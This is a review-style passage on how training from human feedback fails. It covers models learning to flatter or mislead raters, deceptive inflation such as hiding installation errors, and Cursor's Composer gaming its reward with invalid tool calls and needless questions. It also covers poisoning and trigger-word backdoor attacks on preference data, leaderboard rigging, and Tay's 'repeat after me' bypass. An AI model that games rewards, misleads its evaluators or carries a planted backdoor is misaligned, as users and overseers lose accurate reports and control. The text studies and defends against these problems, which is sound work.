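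The training method may explain why Williams and colleagues found harm so reliably. Their version of KTO selected the best- and worst-rated of many conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. A model that almost never writes a harmful reply will seldom include one among the five, so training will seldom have one to reinforce. Williams and colleagues had expected the choice of method to matter little, and thought that methods with better exploration would produce more effective manipulation. The two views are compatible if safety training protects a model only until the search for higher ratings is thorough enough to find the rare harmful replies that earn them.

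### What simulated users can and cannot establish

Simulated users who approve of bad advice do so because researchers prompted them to. In the study by Eshuijs and colleagues, the prompt might describe a user who wants to drink and is looking for a justification. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist and reveal themselves in what they write, but not how many real users are like this or how often they would reward harm.

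Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of users to be vulnerable, which is partly persuasive. The GPT-4o case shows that real users' ratings can favour unhealthy agreement, but there is no sign in it that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues also concede that their action-advice setting is unrealistic, because its users are designed to enjoy the harmful choice.

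Real feedback is also much scarcer. If people rated replies as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, and 2% of raters were gameable, a million replies would bring in about 1,000 ratings, only 20 of them from gameable users. A small company might never collect enough ratings for its assistant to learn to target these users, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would. Real people are also less consistent, since someone who approves of bad advice may later regret it and rate the next reply lower.

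Language models can introduce errors when they supply both the ratings and the measurements. Eshuijs and colleagues had three people score 150 replies for harm, and the model that measured harm agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another, which supports the measurements. But the separate model that played the users agreed poorly with a second model given the same task, so different simulated users might have rewarded different behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that vague concepts and weak experimental designs lead researchers studying deception and sycophancy in AI to read too much into models' behaviour. They argue that many studies need stronger evidence before they can guide decisions on deployment or regulation.

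Williams and colleagues point out that testing manipulation on real users would be expensive and ethically questionable. They instead drew support from an experiment in which real people judged less sensitive material.

### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

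The researchers trained the story model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from people's votes on which chatbot's response was better. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, a check meant to imitate how evaluators test code. RLHF barely improved the answers, but people approved more of them and made more mistakes in judging them.

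| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the story model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own short tests, which even wrong programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

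In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments. The training software cut each story to a small fraction of its length, leaving too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model being trained therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

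The critics repeated the version of the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also did not correct the programming experiment, where the software had also shortened about a third of the prompts.

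According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since people evaluating answers often cannot check a whole source. That defence is partly convincing, but the paper had presented its training as a standard setup, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The human results are still good evidence that a model trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge can mislead people too, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges. For the story task, the best available test suggests the opposite. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

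### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often lack information that the assistant has, and a judge without the story is an extreme case. An assistant may read web pages, run commands or call a booking system, while its rater sees only the final message. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what the assistant does.

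In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. A failed installation leaves an error in the log unless the assistant has added a command that hides errors. An empty log can mean either that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. Installations succeed 60% of the time, and a success looks the same in the log with or without the command.

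The honest installation is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.0 on average. Installing with errors hidden is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6, so the honest installation is better. But suppose the rater believes that only a quarter of empty logs hide a failure. The rater then values an empty log at 0.25 × −6 = −1.5, and installing with errors hidden appears to be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, so RLHF will favour it. With these numbers, the rater would have to believe that more than five in six empty logs hide a failure for the honest installation to score higher.

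Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a system scores better by making raters overestimate its work more. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a wary rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant can then earn a better score by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the system does worse work to show the rater that it did the job.

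Lang and colleagues prove that one or both must occur whenever RLHF ranks a worse policy above the truly best one. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same view, that the rater chooses between views according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. Real raters are less orderly, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

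A developer could try to correct the scores by modelling what raters believe when they see each log. In four small tests with simulated raters, this led to the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But the developer has to know those beliefs, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so no number of comparisons can show that the rater would object only when errors were hidden. The developer would have to show some raters the full record, or find a reliable way for them to question the system about what it did. Checking the payment system before counting a thumbs-up would fix this particular problem for the retailer.

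### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on data from people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from user sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with users, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

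Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%. Attempting the task earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

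Composer's other method was to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Good programmers ask questions too, so the behavior looked reasonable, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

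Both tricks keep bad ratings from reaching the training process without changing the rater's opinion. Asking customers to rate more honestly or modeling their preferences better would not help, because the problem is how the company turns events into rewards.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with because real users want their work done. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. The argument has some merit, since a programmer whose code will not run has good reason to complain, and Cursor can respond within hours. Live training also avoids the mistakes that come with simulating users.

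But their own examples do not show users exposing the cheating. Cursor's monitoring caught the excess questions, and the model used broken calls to exploit a rule that discarded the evidence. Users can object only to what they notice. A subtle security flaw may stay in someone's code for months, and while it goes unnoticed, the lasting edit counts in the model's favour. The GPT-4o update suggests a similar limit, since users in the trial seemed to like it and the problem became clear only after the full release.

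Cursor's argument also makes a large assumption, that the reward truly captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that if it does, raising the reward must improve the model. This is true by definition, but both of their cases arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Live users make some mistakes easier to find, but only if someone looks at more than the reward.

### When a system can change what people want

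An AI system may change what its rater wants, which is a problem even if the rater sees everything and reports honestly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about health until she is content to eat badly. Alice would then be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

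Reinforcement learning usually uses a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores an action a that leads from situation s to situation s′. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may be good under one θ and bad under another, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. If no policy is best under every θ that the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which θ should count.

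Their simplest case concerns Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If Bob's state of mind at each moment determines the score, showing him conspiracy theories T times in a row earns

−100 + 100 · (T − 1).

The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

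An obvious fix, scoring everything by Bob's original preferences, makes the system leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he begins to change his mind. The same fix can also push people into lives they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

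Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people may reasonably reject or allows the system to do very little.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences and may cause later misery |
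| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that course and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step | Allows influence that pays off at once and limits useful planning |
| Privileged reward | A state of mind that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
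| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often leaves only inaction |

They propose the last of these, ParetoUD, themselves. It accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, this protects the original Bob but permits only inaction. The same rule could stop a tutor from giving lessons that a pupil dislikes now but would later value.

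Bob's numbers would also fit that pupil if the lessons score −100 before the pupil understands the subject and +100 afterwards, yet most people would approve of the lessons' influence. No formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the lessons from the conspiracy theories, because the scores contain no information about whether a change of mind is legitimate.

Changing the period over which a system counts rewards does not solve this either. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so counting later rewards discourages it. In Bob's case the effect is the opposite, because influence increases the reward only when the period is long enough. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should therefore help with flattery that people come to regret, but it does not protect against influence that they come to endorse, and may even encourage it.

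These small invented cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that developers know every version of a person's preferences and what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge of preferences strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even then. They do not consider the problem hopeless. People help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no general theory of how to do it, and developers may have to settle for similar judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

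## Poisoned ratings and strategic raters

A system can win undeserved approval from honest raters, but some raters deliberately give false or slanted feedback to change what it learns. This is called *feedback poisoning*. For example, a manufacturer's staff might approve every reply that recommends its kettles, or an annotator with a grudge might mark the worse of two answers as better. The damage depends on how many ratings the attackers control and which parts of the training data they can change.

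| Attacker | The request | The reply | The rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who writes training examples | Chooses it | Can sometimes edit it | Chooses it |
| Hired annotator who only labels | Cannot change it | Cannot change it | Chooses it |
| Ordinary user | Chooses it | Influences it through the request | Chooses it |

Unlike the annotator, an ordinary user decides what to ask. But developers buy the annotator's labels to train on them, whereas they may ignore the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

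### People who write training examples

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who both writes requests and rates the replies. The annotator wanted a chatbot that behaves safely until someone adds a secret trigger word, and then complies with any harmful request. The researchers altered part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and used the set to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

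The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before the attack, the smaller version gave the safer of two answers the higher score 73% of the time. After the researchers altered 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212), this fell to 42.5% when the secret word was present. Without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

The chatbot trained against that reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000), and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Rando and Tramèr consider such a share probably impractical. They suggest that RLHF tolerates some poisoned comparisons for the same reason that it tolerates disagreement between honest annotators. A share of 3% was enough if training ran twice as long or if the attacker targeted a single topic,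 but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Rando and Tramèr also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the annotator's requests in the final stage of training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model, may be easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same data and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Altering a random 0.5% of comparisons gave an average rating of 2.3 after five rounds of training. Altering the 0.5% with the most influence on training gave 3.4, the same as altering a random 4%. However, finding the most influential comparisons required the full dataset and a model already trained on clean data. These comparisons also differed between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those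 of two other models of similar size, so an attacker who used the wrong model to select them would lose much of the advantage.

An attacker who can also rewrite replies can put specific content into them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) edited the preferred replies in 3% of a dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, added a trigger phrase to the requests, and trained 21 models on the result. The trigger raised the rate of mentions, averaged over the four targets, by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable. Size did not explain the difference. The largest Qwen 2.5 model was far more vulnerable than the smallest, but the larger Llama 2 model was far less vulnerable than the smaller one.

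Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share and found that mentions grew exponentially with it. For Tesla and one Llama 3 model, the fitted curve was

log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share. The curve gives a frequency of 0.25% when r is 1%, 4.5% when r is 3% and 79% when r is 5%. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but this curve suggests otherwise. At a share of 0.1% it gives 0.07%, barely above the 0.06% it gives with no poison at all.

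### Annotators who can only choose labels

A more typical annotator receives a request and two replies and can only say which is better, so the only way to cheat is to flip the label. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker wanted to make a chatbot wordier, which costs customers money when they pay by length, while keeping it as safe as before so that nobody would notice.

The researchers' method, RankPoison, flips comparisons in which the longer reply had lost, favouring pairs that differ greatly in length but little in safety. They applied it to 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter model by RLHF. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and answers were longer than the original model's for 73% of requests. When the researchers instead chose at random which of the longer reply's losses to flip, the figure was 57%. The random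 flips also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

RankPoison selects the 5% of comparisons in the whole dataset that are most useful to flip. An ordinary annotator could not do this, because someone hired to label 5% of the comparisons sees only those, and flipping many of them would not serve the attacker's purpose. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the worst case. A lone annotator would probably achieve less than even the random flips did, because the researchers drew those from a pool they had selected from the whole dataset.

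An attacker with full access could manage with fewer flips. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from the fact that a reward model bases its scores on a limited number of features of each reply. Suppose length were the only feature. Flipping one comparison in which the losing reply was 100 words longer would then have the same effect as flipping five in which it was 20 words longer. In general, let vᵢ be the difference in features between the two replies in comparison i, and let aᵢ be the change that an existing attack makes to its label. The cheapest equivalent attack uses the changes zᵢ that

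minimise Σ |zᵢ|, subject to Σ zᵢvᵢ = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

with every label staying within its allowed range. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of changes satisfy this condition, and some are much cheaper than others.

Kusaka and colleagues applied this to RankPoison's choices. It reduced the number of flips by 20–30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8–13% on one of about 74,000. On a dataset of 3,820, it gave no reduction, because the models had more features than there were comparisons. The attacks with fewer flips were often weaker. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. Even with the reduction, the attacker would have had to flip at least 5,600 labels.

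Theory can also show when an attack is impossible. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified form of DPO in which each flip changes the pull of the data on the model by a fixed amount, at most 2β. To make training settle on a policy of the attacker's choice, the flips must cancel the pull g that the honest data would exert at that policy. The attacker therefore needs at least

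|g| / (2β)

flips. With β at 0.1 and a pull of 20, that is 100 flips, and usually more, since flips rarely all push in the same direction. The researchers tested their attack on small sets of real comparisons, where it found the right flips. But they had built each test so that a solution with few flips existed, so the results show that the search works and not that real targets are within reach.

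An attacker must flip far more labels to make a model misbehave everywhere than to make it misbehave only when a trigger appears. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping a carefully chosen 25% of labels did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%. Randomly flipping half the labels destroys all the information in them, so an attacker who controls that many has little need to choose them carefully.

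### Users with a thumbs button

An ordinary user can't write the model's replies or see anyone else's ratings, but can get the model to sometimes make a false statement, then approve that statement and disapprove of the true alternative. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could teach a model something false. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings using KTO, the same method as in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of the ratings, and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset.

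In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description over the true answer in 5% of test questions before training, and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Each question had only two options, so the weaker version reduced the model's accuracy to about chance. The rate for false financial headlines rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

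However, multiple-choice questions overstate the effect users would see. When the researchers asked the model openly what the animal was, it answered from its earlier knowledge, even with 40% of the ratings poisoned. In a larger run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated false claims in 16% of its answers. Under DPO, the figures were 11% for the test questions and 5% for open answers. These effects are much weaker than those under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable.

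The attack on programming is more worrying. The attacker approved code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. After only 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote such code in 60% of open tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. A programmer might not notice the missing check, because the code runs as expected.

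### Why a large crowd may not help

A few dishonest users can supply most of the feedback on a narrow subject, even when millions of honest users rate replies on other subjects. Suppose there are 300 false ratings among a million. They make up 0.03% of the total, but if they all concern one small firm's kettle, and only 20 honest users have ever rated a reply about it, they make up 94% of the feedback on the kettle. If nobody else has asked about the kettle, all of the feedback on it is false.

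If 300 comparisons favour the false claim that the kettle is dangerous and 20 favour the true claim that it is safe, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score for the false claim is log(300/20), or about 2.7 points, higher. The other 999,680 ratings do not enter the calculation, and would matter only if the model learned something from them that carried over, such as a general preference for claims supported by evidence.

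Ratings are also scarce. If users rated as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, a million messages would produce about 1,000 honest ratings, and an attacker who added 300 more would supply 23% of the total.

Hillel and colleagues found some support for this argument. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of questions. They concluded that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded nearly the opposite, because their backdoor needed a certain share of the data. The results may differ because of how much honest feedback opposed each attack. Almost nothing in an ordinary dataset contradicts a particular false headline, but a backdoor that unlocks every kind of harmful request has to overcome thousands of comparisons that favour refusing. The same applies to the bound on label flips, because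 the pull g comes from honest comparisons that oppose the attacker's aim, and comparisons on unrelated subjects add little to it.

These results don't prove that 300 ratings in a million would work. The most diluted attack that Hillel and colleagues report had one false rating for every 100 honest ones, while the kettle example has one for every 3,333. An obscure subject also limits how many people would see the false claim, though it could still harm the firm that makes the kettle.

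### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters misreport their preferences to make a system they share with people of different tastes suit them better, not to damage it. Suppose five customers tell the retailer how long replies should be, and their true preferences are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 words. If they all answer truthfully and the retailer uses the average, replies will be 50 words long. If the customer who wants 80 words asks for 230 instead, the average rises to 80.

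Raters who compare replies can't submit an absurd number, but they can still exaggerate. Suppose half the raters slightly prefer brief replies and choose them 60% of the time, while the other half choose them 40% of the time. Brief replies then win half the comparisons, and training favors neither style. If the first group starts choosing the brief reply every time, brief replies win 70% of comparisons. The score gap becomes log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and with β at 0.1 training makes brief replies about 4,800 times as common as detailed ones. The second group can restore the balance by exaggerating too, but then the developer can no longer tell that both preferences were mild.

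Better rules can sometimes remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the retailer uses the median of the five requested lengths, replies will be 50 words long whether the last customer asks for 80 words or 230. Nobody can gain by exaggerating as long as each person has one ideal length and likes replies less the further they are from it. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, and it is hard to extend to replies that differ in tone, detail and caution at once.

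Wang, Wu and colleagues point to a general obstacle, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules that choose one of three or more options from people's rankings without using chance. If any option can win and no single person always decides, somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so it need not apply to the median.

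Payments can also discourage strategic ratings. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard tool in economics, people state what an outcome is worth to them and pay for any loss their vote imposes on others. Suppose Ann values brief replies at £3 and Cara values them at £2, while Ben values detailed replies at £4. Brief replies win by £5 to £4. Ann pays £2, because without her Ben would have beaten Cara by that amount. Ben could win by claiming detailed replies are worth £10 to him, but he would then owe £5 for something worth £4. Each person does best by stating their true value, but a group can sometimes do better by colluding to misstate theirs.

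A retailer can hardly charge customers for clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it could use payments to influence hired annotators, for example by giving them a bonus when their labels agree with other annotators' labels more often than chance would predict. This encourages care, but it can also teach annotators to guess the majority view instead of giving their own, and annotators who collude would agree with one another perfectly.

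### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LMArena face a similar problem. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A high rank attracts customers and investors, so companies and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

On the scale that such sites commonly use, a model that faces equally strong rivals gains

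400 · log₁₀(wins / losses)

points over them. Suppose a model has 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses. With 300 false wins, it gains about 10 points, which matters only if its neighbours are very close. If it is new and has 500 of each, the same 300 votes are worth 82 points. Recently added models are therefore the easiest to promote, and they are also the ones that people are most curious about.

Hiding the models' names makes rigging slower. If a site picks two of 100 models at random for each vote, a given model appears in 2% of votes, so a cheat trying to promote it would have to go through about 15,000 votes to see it 300 times. The cheat also has to recognise the model, which is easier if it has a distinctive style. The cheat can still use some votes in which the model doesn't appear by voting against its close rivals, because its rank depends on their scores too.

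A rigged leaderboard can also affect training, because developers may use the rankings to choose between versions of a model or train reward models on the votes. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers was trained on leaderboard votes. A leaderboard can require accounts, limit how often each person votes and discard votes from people who always favour one company, but each measure also drives away some honest voters or blocks their votes.

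### Defences and what they cost

Two attempts to filter out poisoned ratings had little success. Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that the reward model found hardest to fit. The share of requests with longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, so most of the attack survived. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%, probably because the filter also removed honest comparisons that taught the model about safety. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried methods that detect poisoned images by their unusual position in a network's internal representation. The poisoned comparisons did not stand out in this way, even when they made up 5% of the data.

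A developer can also limit the damage without identifying the culprits. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping the label on a given comparison would change training. The change depends only on how different the two replies are, not on whether the label is honest. Their method removes the K comparisons with the largest effects, where K is a guess at the maximum number of labels an attacker could have flipped. A milder version gives those comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

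Removing comparisons also distorts honest data. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. The 100 largest effects average 0.15, and the next largest is 0.1. Without any defence, flipping the top 100 would shift the average pull on the model by at most 100 × 0.15 / 10,000, or 0.0015. After trimming, the worst remaining attack shifts it by about 0.0010, but losing the 100 comparisons may shift it by up to another 0.0025, by the paper's formula. The guaranteed limit with trimming is therefore 0.0035, which is worse than the 0.0015 limit with no defence.

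The actual distortion may be much smaller than this limit, and the paper reports that trimming helps most when an attacker has concentrated on the most influential comparisons. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not rank the methods. A developer who sees no sign of an attack would lose the pairs in which the two replies differ most, for an uncertain benefit.

The training method makes some difference. Fu and colleagues compared five kinds of preference tuning under an attack meant to make replies less helpful or less safe. The average damage was 30 points under DPO and 23 under IPO, the most resistant method. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the damage only to 29, perhaps because random mistakes partly cancel out while an attacker's flips all push the same way. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a larger β also reduced the harm, with the usual drawback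 that the model learns less from honest feedback.

Taking a majority vote among several annotators can give little protection against malicious ones, because honest annotators often disagree. Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious and the majority of three decides. Two or more of the three will be malicious in only 0.7% of comparisons. But if two honest annotators differ on 30% of pairs, a single malicious colleague casts the deciding vote in those cases. Malicious annotators then decide 4.8% of labels, almost as many as the 5% they would decide with one annotator per comparison, and the developer has paid three times as much. Majority voting works well against labels that every honest person would reject, such as a preference for bomb-making instructions, but it does little against a slight bias towards longer answers.

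Separating annotators' tasks is cheaper. Rando and Tramèr note that one person could write the request and another could rank the replies, so that no single annotator controls both the trigger and the label. Developers could also use new requests in the final stage of training. Both steps remove conditions the backdoor relied on, though the poisoned data remains.

Thumbs from ordinary users need different protection, because usually nobody else has rated the same reply. The retailer could count at most five ratings per account, so 300 false ratings would require 60 accounts. It could also ignore feedback on a subject until enough different customers have rated it. This would protect the small kettle firm from a single malicious user, but the assistant would learn nothing from honest complaints about rare products. Using a user's whole record to decide how much to trust their ratings can also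 help, at least when an attacker's other behaviour looks suspicious. The most reliable protection is to avoid using ratings for questions that have checkable answers. The retailer already knows its own return deadline, so ratings from a ring of resellers should have no effect on what the assistant says about it.

### How likely such attacks are

The more effective attacks tend to be open to fewer people. People who can write training examples can plant the most specific behaviour, but few outsiders can add examples to a company's private data. Public datasets are more exposed, since a developer who downloads one usually can't trace where every example came from. Hired annotators are numerous, but the experiments required thousands of coordinated flips, chosen with knowledge that annotators don't have. Anyone can use a thumbs button, but the evidence for that attack comes from small models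 and is strongest for narrow subjects and coding habits.

Outsiders can't judge the risk for any particular product, because they seldom know how a company filters its ratings, how much weight it gives them or whether it uses them at all. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can enter the training of a major chatbot, but not that a small group could have steered the result. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial system, and they acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. They say they told the major providers about the weakness.

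In all these studies, researchers experimentally attacked their own copies of models and datasets. A real attack would be hard to recognise from outside, because a false claim planted through ratings looks like any other chatbot mistake, and a single flipped label looks like an honest difference of opinion. OpenAI needed several months to trace the source of ChatGPT's goblins, even though it had full access to the training data and nobody was trying to hide the cause.

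## Trolls and systems that learn from conversation

False ratings mostly change how often a system gives replies it could already produce. A system that learns from its users' messages can also learn new replies, because training treats those messages as examples to imitate. This makes it vulnerable to trolls, hostile users who act for amusement or malice without a wider plan.

### Microsoft's Tay

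On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that the company called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised that it would get smarter as people chatted with it. Within a day, Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, including some that praised Hitler and others that called feminism a cancer. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and took Tay offline after less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay’s Trespasses* (2025), a university case study.

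In its apology, quoted in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017), Microsoft said it had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it. It blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but, as the BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay*, did not identify the vulnerability. Tay came back on 30 March with a different fault. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described it as stuck in a loop, talking to itself and flooding its followers' feeds.

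### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning, because Tay would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows a user trying to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which declined to comment on such issues. The user then succeeded with "repeat after me", so the command apparently bypassed whatever had produced the refusal.

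Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan began trolling Tay at 11:00, with little effect. At about 16:50 somebody discovered the command by chance, and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases and reused them in other conversations, but he withdrew this claim later that day because he could find no case of Tay reusing a dictated phrase without the command.

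Tay also posted some offensive tweets without being told to repeat a user's words. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that Tay sent the article's reporter a tweet about rape after a mild taunt about pop singers. But Tay could have produced such sentences by combining words from its pre-launch training data, so they are weak evidence that it learned from trolls.

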